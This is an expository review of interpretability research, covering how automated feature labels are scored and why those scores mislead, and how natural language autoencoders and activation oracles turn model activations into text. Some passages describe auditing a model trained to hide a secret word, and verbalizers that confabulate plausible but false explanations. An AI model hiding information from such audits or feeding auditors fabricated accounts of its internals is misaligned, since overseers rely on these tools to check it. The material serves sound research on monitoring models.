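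For the real neurons, the figures below give the percentage of cases in which the score fell by more than a negligible amount.

| Metric | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, on evenly sampled inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
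| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |

Only 5 of the 18 metrics passed, including F1 and correlation on evenly sampled inputs. The versions that people commonly use to score labels did badly on broad labels. Simulation scoring uses correlation on top and random passages, while detection and fuzzing usually report balanced accuracy or AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one.

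Most of these failures occur because the features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and its label fits all of those passages plus an equal number in which the feature is inactive. The label is wrong for half the passages it fits, but those are only about one in 10,000 of the inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy over the whole corpus is 0.99995. A test with 100 inactive passages has a 1 percent chance of including one that would expose the error.

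Sampling evenly would solve this in principle. Oikarinen and colleagues found that, for neurons whose role is already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, correlation on evenly sampled inputs was the best metric for telling right labels from wrong ones. But an even sample of 100 passages would usually include none that activate a feature this rare. Researchers oversample the passages that activate a feature most strongly because they can't afford to have a judge read tens of thousands of passages for every feature.

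Testing a label only on top-activating examples makes it look better than it is, for two reasons. First, an explainer that has read only the strongest examples writes a label that fits them but misses weaker activity, and testing on more of the strongest examples doesn't reveal this. Paulo and colleagues found that the accuracy of such labels drops on weakly activating passages. Second, the test doesn't penalise a label for being too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) observes that most evaluations of neuron explanations examine only the top-activating inputs, which amounts to measuring recall alone.

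### What a feature responds to and what it does

All the tests so far check which inputs make a feature active, not how the model then uses the feature in its computation. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and a label such as "full stops" would fit equally well in both cases.

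Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons carry the concepts named in their GPT-4 labels. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" correctly. The experimenters run it again, but replace the activity of the labeled neurons with the values they take when the prompt says 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such tests for common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. On most tasks, the labeled neurons changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones were active on the relevant tokens.

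The labels are only part of the reason for this result. Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that could change the model's behaviour on its own, and they suspect that neurons are the wrong unit to study. However, the gap between the two ways of choosing neurons shows that better choices were available and that the labels did not identify them.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found a similar gap for sparse autoencoder features. One feature is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Both descriptions are correct, but only the combination suggests that the feature's role is to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

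They compared the usual labels with labels written from a feature's effects. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token, and shows the explainer which tokens score highest and lowest. Another amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Each label then faced two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and five that should not. The label passes if the first group activates the feature more on average.
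- **Output test.** The model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the experimenters amplify the feature. A judge compares the results with texts produced by amplifying two other features, and passes the label if it can pick out the right set. Guessing succeeds a third of the time.

Labels written from activating passages usually scored higher on the input test, and labels written from effects usually scored higher on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both. Even with combined evidence, the judge in the output test picked the right texts only about 66 percent of the time for features of the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. For features of the layers' own outputs, it did so 45 to 50 percent of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly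 noisy, so some of these failures may be the judge's errors. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests built from generated examples, like the input test, favour labels that are too narrow. For example, the label "greyhounds" would probably pass the input test for a feature that responds to dog racing in general.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other. For another 23 percent, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 percent they had no clear relation.

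The usual procedure cannot label features that appear "dead", because nothing in the researchers' corpus activates them and so there are no passages to show the explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that these features affect, and activated 62 percent of the apparently dead residual-stream features in their sample and 9 percent of those from the layers' own outputs.

Paulo and colleagues found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. One feature in their study makes a model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A low score on an input test may therefore mean that the researchers described the feature's inputs when they should have described its effects.

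### Label scores in 2026

Prediction tests remain standard. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to train better sparse autoencoders, an explainer reads 15 passages per feature, and a judge predicts whether the feature is active on 15 others. Some researchers skip the prediction step, as in *ScopeSAE* (2026), where GPT-4o reads a feature's top-activating passages, describes the feature and gives it a score in one response. The score measures how coherent the strongest examples look to GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether the description would predict when the feature is active on new passages.

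*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that interprets features from both the input and output sides. The pass-or-fail verdicts based on its scores matched those of each of two human annotators on at least 37 of 40 features. But the annotators rated how plausible the interpretations were, and a plausible interpretation can be false.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feature gets the same score when researchers change the corpus, the random draw of example passages, the explainer model or the wording of the label, none of which should matter. It measured stability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When only the random draw changed, the stability of simulation scores was about zero on both models tested, and the stability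 of detection scores was 0.18 on one and 0.07 on the other. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another little or no more than they would by chance.

Averages over many features were much steadier, as averages over many sentences were in machine translation, but comparisons between systems were again unreliable. Researchers often use average label scores to argue that one sparse autoencoder design is more interpretable than another, yet the choices van der Ben and colleagues varied affected the scores more than the design did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the design for less than 7 percent.

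They rate detection as the most stable test overall and fuzzing as unreliable, partly because merely rewording the label changes fuzzing scores. Fuzzing agreed well with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but a test can agree with people under one set of conditions and give different answers under another. The study covers only two models and one judge, so its exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

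Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that simple rules can beat the language-model judges without using the label. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels, stores fuzzing results for passages. Its software cuts these passages so that the token where the feature is most active usually falls in the middle. On inactive passages, the software almost never marks the middle token. A rule that accepts a passage whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, against 0.838 for the judges. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, wherever they fall, did nearly as well (0.969).

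OpenAI's simulation data has a similar weakness. The files list each neuron's five most active passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4, which used the labels and did not see the passages' order, scored 0.160. A method can therefore outscore GPT-4 by identifying the active passages, even without knowing which words in them matter.

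Chen then tested whether the labels contribute anything once such cues are removed. On ordinary web text cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. The labels evidently carry information about when features are active. Jev's rankings of features with and without the position cue correlated at 0.73, so Chen did not show that the cues distort rankings. The cues do make the level of a score hard to interpret, since 0.84 on a fuzzing test is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label gets 0.98. Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score beside every label score, and van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several random draws.

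### Which round-trip failures recur

Repair is as much a problem here as in translation, because a simulator reads the passage as well as the label and can fill in what the label leaves out. Given the label "words related to racing" and the passage "Six greyhounds left the traps", it would probably predict activity on "greyhounds" and "traps", though the label mentions neither dogs nor equipment. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels.

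Chen's results suggest how much a scorer can guess without a label. A small model trained on Neuronpedia's passages and labels scored 0.526 on new features, and the same model trained without labels scored 0.438. The shuffled labels don't rule out this kind of guessing, because they point the simulator to the wrong words, whereas a vague label leaves it free to choose the most likely words in the passage.

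A round trip also gives a top score to any label that lets the simulator recover the feature's activity, whatever the reason. If every passage about dog racing in the corpus is British, "British sport" may predict a dog-racing feature nearly as well as "dog racing" does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a predictive test cannot distinguish a label for what a direction does from a label for something correlated with it, and that the second kind may fail when the data change. Passages that fit only one of the competing labels, such as one about dog racing in Florida, can reveal that a label names only a correlate of the inputs that activate the feature. Finding out what the feature does requires changing it and observing the output.

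Low scores are also hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 3.1 70B on the same labels, so Llama's low scores were partly due to the simulator. A low score can come from the label or the simulator, just as a poor back-translation can come from the forward or the back translator. It can also come from the feature itself, which may respond to several unrelated things and have no accurate short description.

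Other failures from translation matter less here. Paraphrase is not an obstacle because the test compares numbers. The explainer cannot copy the test passages' activity into the label if it is never shown those passages. This safeguard depends on the software keeping them separate. Chen found that a public tool for scoring labels drew 10 of its 50 test passages for each feature from passages it had already shown the explainer.

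The explainer and the simulator may still share misconceptions, especially when one model does both jobs, as GPT-4 did for OpenAI. But they are unlikely to develop a private code, because nobody trains them together to improve the score. The research lab Transluce does optimize for the score slightly, by generating several labels for each neuron and keeping the one with the best simulation score. The risk of a private code is much greater for verbalizers that describe whole activations, because their training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor.

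## Natural language autoencoders: turning an activation into text and back

An *autoencoder* is a network trained to convert its input into a restricted code and then recover the input from that code. The code is a short list of dictionary directions in a sparse autoencoder and a passage of English in a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). In an NLA, a verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a second model, the *reconstructor*, turns the text back into an activation.

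Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, with NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with independently proposing a similar design, the Consistency Lens, in 2023.

### One round trip

The method needs three copies of the same language model. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the first copy is called the target model. It stays unchanged and supplies the activations, while the other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. A round trip has five steps:

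1. The target model reads a text. The researchers record its activation $h$ at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network, and rescale the vector to length one.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. Before its first layer, a language model replaces each token of a prompt with a vector called the token's *embedding*. At one position in this prompt, the researchers substitute $h$, multiplied by a constant, for the embedding.
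3. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ token by token, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. Two runs on the same activation therefore usually give different explanations.
4. The reconstructor reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt, which asks for a summary of it. The researchers have removed every layer after the one that $h$ came from, so the reconstructor ends in an activation instead of a word. They take this activation at the prompt's last token and apply an *affine map*, which multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The result is the reconstruction $\hat{h}$.
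5. The error is $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors.

The constant that multiplies $h$ makes it much longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, but they have not studied this carefully.

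The affine map is needed because the reconstructor reads a description, while the target model read the original text. Šekrst and Geld explain that these two inputs produce vectors in different regions of the same space, and that the map moves vectors from one region to the other.

Real explanations are longer than the invented one about a whippet race in Leeds. The explanation of the carrot couplet has five paragraphs with headings such as "Recognizable joke template", and the last paragraph describes the final token.

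### Fraction of variance explained

The raw error is hard to interpret, because some collections of activations vary more than others. The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) compares it with the error of a system that ignores the explanations and always guesses the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. The following example uses four invented activations with two entries each.

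| Text | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhound race | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Horse race | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Showjumping | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Cake recipe | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Average | (0.6, 0.6) | | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The FVE is $1 - 0.07/0.28 = 0.75$, which is typical of a fully trained NLA. But the reconstruction for the horse race is no better than guessing the mean, and the one for showjumping is worse. The whole gain comes from the greyhound race and the recipe, whose activations lie far from the mean. An NLA can therefore have a good FVE even if its explanations of some activations are useless.

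### Training

An unmodified copy of the target model makes a poor verbalizer. It was never trained on inputs in which an activation from a later layer replaces an embedding, so it outputs nonsense. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut texts at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token before each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 writes a summary of the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This stage alone usually raises the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

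The prompt asks Claude to summarize each text by naming the four or five features most important to a language model predicting what comes next. For example, one text about Korean history breaks off partway through the name of the Joseon dynasty. In its summary, Claude notes that the name needs completing, the style is that of a formal chronicle, and the narrative is moving on to a cabinet meeting.

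Claude sees only the text, so these summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. The warm start is probably also why verbalizers mostly make claims about the input, since they first learned to imitate summaries of it.

The second stage uses no summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation in a batch, and the reconstructor predicts an activation from each one. The two models then learn in different ways:

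- **The reconstructor learns by regression.** The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the squared error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.
- **The verbalizer learns by reinforcement.** Its weights affect the error only through its random choice of words, so the software cannot trace the error back through the text in the same way. It instead rewards the verbalizer for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions, which makes similar wording more likely in future.

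For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a reinforcement method called GRPO, which compares explanations of the same activation with one another. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed the same recipe on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with eight explanations per activation. Suppose, with invented numbers and only four explanations, that the greyhound activation gives these results:

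| Explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| A greyhound race | 0.04 |
| A whippet race in Leeds | 0.08 |
| A report about dogs | 0.12 |
| A text about sport | 0.16 |

The average error is 0.10, so training makes the first two explanations more likely and the last two less likely. It favours the explanation that describes a whippet race in Leeds over the one that describes a report about dogs, although only the latter is true of the input. The reconstructor can produce a vector closer to the right one from a specific explanation with errors than from a vague one without errors.

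The actual reward is the negative logarithm of the error, so halving the error earns the same bonus whether the error was large or small. The researchers also subtract a penalty:

$$\beta \, D_{KL}\big(AV \,\|\, AV_{\text{init}}\big)$$

$AV$ is the verbalizer's current probability distribution over the next token, and $AV_{\text{init}}$ is its distribution just after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the verbalizer has moved from its initial way of writing, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this change.

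FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The Claude NLAs finished training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. The Hugging Face model card for an open NLA, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists 0.752 on the kind of text used in training.

### Where readability comes from, and truth does not

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. As in any round-trip test, gibberish would score perfectly if the reconstructor could turn it into the right vector.

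Readability comes from other parts of the training. Both models start as copies of a language model that already writes English, the warm start teaches them a particular kind of English, and the penalty discourages the verbalizer from departing from it. Because of the warm start, the finished explanations still have the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries. In some early experiments without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising.

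The penalty slows the decline in writing quality during training but does not stop it. For example, one explanation of the carrot couplet contains the phrase "it's what he'd eat it", which would count as a fluency error in a translation. The reward may be partly responsible. In informal experiments, a reward without the logarithm trained more slowly but produced noticeably better writing at the same FVE.

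No part of the training recipe directly supports truth, but there is some indirect support. The reconstructor first learns what words imply from summaries that are presumably mostly accurate, so a false word should usually lead it towards the wrong vector. But this holds only while the reconstructor keeps interpreting words in their ordinary sense, which the joint training does not require. To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had to add a separate reward for true ones.

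The verbalizer could also score well without translating the activation, by reproducing the input text word for word, since the reconstructor would then process nearly the same text as the target model. Explanations sometimes quote the input verbatim, but they cannot reproduce all of it because the verbalizer can write fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

A reconstructor is also unreliable for scoring descriptions from other sources. In the Neuronpedia blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) tried using one to score the labels of sparse autoencoder features. They gave it each label and compared the vector it predicted with the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad. Lin and Chanin suspect the approach is flawed, since a feature's direction is a different sort of vector from a whole activation. The labels are also far shorter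 than the texts a reconstructor is trained on, so a bad score may have little to do with whether the label is accurate.

### Evaluations with known answers

The training objective does not reward informative explanations, so the evidence that training produces them comes mainly from five evaluations with known answers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built. In each, a language model judges whether the explanations reveal the expected information.

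In one of them, CoT Hints, the target model reads roughly 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always marks a wrong answer in others, and the explanation has to show which. Other evaluations concern user traits evident from the conversation, such as gender or occupation, and whether ethical concern motivated an assistant's answer.

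The gains appeared for all three Claude models, though some were small. On the Classification evaluation, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83 to 86 percent, which removes less than a fifth of its errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may lack the missing information, the evaluation may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words.

FVE did not reliably indicate which NLA was most informative. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. The comparison is imperfect because the target models differ in ability and the NLAs had different training budgets. Even so, it means that an FVE of 0.7 on one model cannot be read as better or worse than 0.6 on another.

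Bazzani and Mossing found that FVE and informativeness can also separate within a single training run. They tracked a different set of evaluations over 500 training steps on Qwen3-8B, averaging 12 runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that they diverged:

| What the explanation should reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model has learned to hide | Kept rising for most of training |
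| A concept that the experimenters injected into the model | Kept rising for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed about the same |
| The age group of a blog's author | Stayed about the same |
| A plausible technique for solving a maths problem | Fell |
| The period in which a book was written | Fell |

The last two scores fell while reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing think the verbalizer may have dropped details that an auditor would want to make room for details that helped the reconstructor more. For the scores that stayed flat, they suspect that the activations contain little of the relevant information. For example, whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and one activation may not be enough to determine that. CoT Hints is easier in this respect because the position of the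 squares is a fact about the input.

These results come from one small model and do not contradict the steady gains on the Claude models, which came from other evaluations. But they show that a rising FVE does not prove that the explanations are becoming more useful.

### An independent version

Chalnev arrived at nearly the same method independently. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, presents it as a form of *cycle consistency*, which uses the round trip as a training signal. The main differences are these:

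| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Chalnev |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Three Claude models and several open ones | Qwen3-8B |
| Verbalizer | A separate copy of the model | A small set of extra weights added to the model |
| How the activation enters | Replaces a token's embedding | Added to the running state at layer 1 |
| Warm start | Summaries written by Claude | Questions about activations, and prediction of nearby tokens |
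| Reconstruction taken from | The last token of the prompt | A weighted average over all tokens |
| Reward | Based on squared error | Cosine similarity |
| Penalty for moving away from | The verbalizer after its warm start | The original language model |
| Length of explanation | Up to about 500 tokens | 128 tokens |

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and is 1 when they point the same way. If both vectors have length one, the squared error is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the two rewards rank explanations in the same order. Chalnev reports a similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to a squared error of about 0.4. Converting this into an FVE requires knowing how much the activations vary.

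Chalnev acknowledges that the verbalizer often preserved the structure of a situation but replaced the people and objects. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Even so, the explanations were distinctive. When Chalnev turned each of 1,000 explanations back into a vector, the nearest of the 1,000 original activations was the right one 95.7 percent of the time.

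An explanation can thus identify an activation while leaving out much of what it contains. Chalnev showed this by having GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the explanations and comparing its scores with those of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that answered the same questions directly from the activations. The probe scored higher on all six tasks, with 94.2 percent against 91.5 on whether a news story was about sport and 88.5 percent against 72.5 on whether a review was positive. When asked to identify a text's language from the explanations, GPT-5 did no better than chance until Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data.

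Arithmetic was the clearest case. For 50 sums with two-digit answers, the explanations never gave the right answer, though they included its first digit about half the time. A probe at the same position got the first digit right every time, so the activation contained information that the verbalizer left out. Chalnev calls the work an interim report, and a larger model with longer explanations might do better.

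### Verbalizers that learn from known answers

An NLA learns mostly by translating activations into text and back. Other verbalizers learn from examples that pair each activation with a question and its correct answer. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach, called LatentQA, in 2024.

Correct answers about a vector are difficult to obtain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes how LatentQA obtains them. A commercial language model writes a *control prompt*, which gives the target model some known property, together with a question and answer about that property. In one example, a user asks the assistant to build its next reply around a paradox in quantum mechanics. The accompanying question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer mentions logical paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

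As *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes the training, the researchers put the activation $h$ in the place of one token in the verbalizer's prompt, add the question $q$, and penalise the verbalizer only for its answer:

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid h, q, a_{<i})$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the correct answer and $a_{<i}$ the tokens before it. The sum is small when the verbalizer gives the correct answer a high probability. Training therefore penalizes wrong answers directly, whereas NLA training penalizes an error only if it makes the reconstruction less accurate.

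In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) extended LatentQA from narrow uses, such as describing what a model believes about a user, to questions of any kind. They trained their verbalizers, called activation oracles, on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on tasks very unlike the training data. Anthropic's accompanying post, also titled *Activation Oracles*, describes a model that plays the party game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word it has learned never to state. When asked about the model's activations, an oracle can name the word.

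In supervised training, researchers can use only questions whose answers they already know, and they have to trust the verbalizer to generalise to the rest. The user also has to think of the right question. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations had referred to Russian well before the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle about Russian.

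A question can also suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, slightly rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 percent in either direction. When asked to explain an assistant's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up theory about memorable brand names. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar trouble with publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and prompts for more specific answers produced confident fabrications. Many of their apparent successes could have come from decoding and paraphrasing the words near the activation.

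The two approaches can be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took verbalizers from several stages of NLA training and trained them further on LatentQA's questions. All of them beat an oracle with no earlier practice in reading activations. But a verbalizer that had only the warm start sometimes beat those that also had reinforcement learning. A simpler preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the words just before an activation, was often about as good. So NLA training teaches a model something general about reading activations, but simpler training can teach most of it.

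### Cost

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Neuronpedia, which hosts NLAs for two open models, limits each user to 120 requests an hour, with at most 16 tokens explained per request. At that rate, a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours.

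Training also takes a lot of compute, because it involves reinforcement learning on two full language models. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open model of moderate size, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Users therefore have to choose which tokens to read about, and may miss the ones that matter. Bazzani and Mossing tried explaining the average activation of neighbouring tokens, which reduces the compute needed in proportion to the number of tokens averaged. The results depended on how widely the information was spread across tokens. A Taboo player's secret word appeared mostly in explanations of tokens at the start of its reply, so averaging over more tokens steadily diluted that information. When a model invented a fact and wrote several sentences about it, averaging made the explanations more likely to reveal the invention, until the averaged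 span became longer than the invented passage.

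## What a high reconstruction score leaves unchecked

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can contain false claims about an activation even when a reconstructor can use it to nearly recover the original activation. A high reconstruction score shows that the text is sufficient for recovering the activation, not that the explanation is mostly right.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

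The main example is an explanation with two clauses. The first links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", which *identifies* the activation by narrowing down where it lies in activation space. The second describes the activation as the model's decision to soften bad news, which *characterizes* it by giving it a role in the model's computation.

If the first clause already contains everything the reconstructor can use, deleting the second clause would not change the score. Neither would replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Yet the three versions would give a reader three different ideas about the model.

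In practice, the second clause would probably move the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score then depends on where the wording moves the vector, so a false clause that moves it to nearly the same place as a true one will score nearly as well. They also give an example with two true descriptions. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each. But if the model is working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase gives a reader any idea of how it got to Texas.

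One objection is that characterizing words can matter a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in some explanations, turned both versions into vectors, and used the difference to change the target model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but think it shows only that the two words lead to different regions of activation space. They would intervene on the model to settle the separate question of whether the activation plays the role that the word suggests.

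The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often. If false claims usually made the reconstructor produce a vector far from the right one, the score would still be a good practical guide to truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got some evidence on this by deleting single claims about the input. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

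Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the score rewarded closeness to the text, because true claims are usually the closest. The deletions also covered only claims about the input, so they provide no evidence about claims like the one about softening bad news.

### Training an NLA on false descriptions

The verbalizer first learns to write explanations from Claude's summaries, so one way to test whether good reconstruction requires true explanations is to make those summaries false. In 2026, researchers tried this by using Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, and their control, trained on ordinary summaries, reached an FVE of 0.70.

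They first tested whether training would remove text that was merely useless. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato, to every one of Claude's summaries, and the verbalizer learned to end every explanation with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, about an eighth of the total.

Next, they had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to Carthage's merchant networks. This was harder to remove, but only 9 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end of training, 2 explanations in 1,000 still mentioned it, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for it.

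The researchers attribute the removal of the Carthage text to the verbalizer's 150-token limit. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information, so the verbalizer gets more reward by spending those tokens on words that vary with the activation. This is mildly reassuring about the warm start, because an irrelevant habit in Claude's summaries is unlikely to survive training. But the reward removed the Carthage text because it was uninformative, and would also have removed a true sentence that was equally uninformative.

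The third variation used false but potentially informative text. Claude had to identify the features of each passage that mattered for predicting what came next, then write something related to them but untrue. For a passage about a Latin American textile craft, it wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. The researchers trained one NLA on these descriptions and compared it with the control. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the explanations of 1,000 new texts claim by claim, giving partial credit for partly correct claims.

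| | Control | Started on false descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the input after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the input at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with almost the same reconstruction score (FVE), although the control made about eleven times as many true claims. Someone comparing only their FVEs would have had no reason to prefer either. Even the control became less accurate during training, losing nearly two thirds of its true claims while its FVE rose.

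The researchers offer two hypotheses for why such false text scores so well on reconstruction. One is that a few true words account for most of the score. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the final word of the passage correctly. Earlier work also found that deleting the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. An NLA that the researchers trained on the last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

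The other hypothesis is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. For instance, if Claude tended to misattribute Latin American crafts to Portugal, the word "Portugal" would help the reconstructor recover an activation about Latin America. The false claims would then mislead a human reader but still be useful to the reconstructor, whereas under the first hypothesis they are mostly padding.

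Giving the false explanations to the control's reconstructor could help tell the hypotheses apart. If reconstruction depends mostly on the quoted final words, the control's reconstructor should perform nearly as well as the original, because it has also learned to use them. If the false claims are signals, it should perform much worse.

The experiment used one small and fairly old model, and even its control was far less accurate than Anthropic's best NLA. For Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24 percent of claims about specific details were. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy falls during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that confabulation grows. It proposes a different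 training objective, Flow-NLA, to slow that growth. Even a flat rate means that training improved reconstruction without making the claims more accurate.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the score depends on each specific claim. The test first needs a version of the reconstruction score on which 0 means chance. Let the *floor* be the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and activations that they were not meant to match. The *normalized reconstruction* of an activation $h$ is then

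$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no closer than a mismatched pair scores 0.

To test a claim $c$ in an explanation $z$, a language model changes that claim to a different one and leaves everything else alone, producing $z_{\neg c}$. The drop in the score is

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

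A claim is *grounded* if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$.

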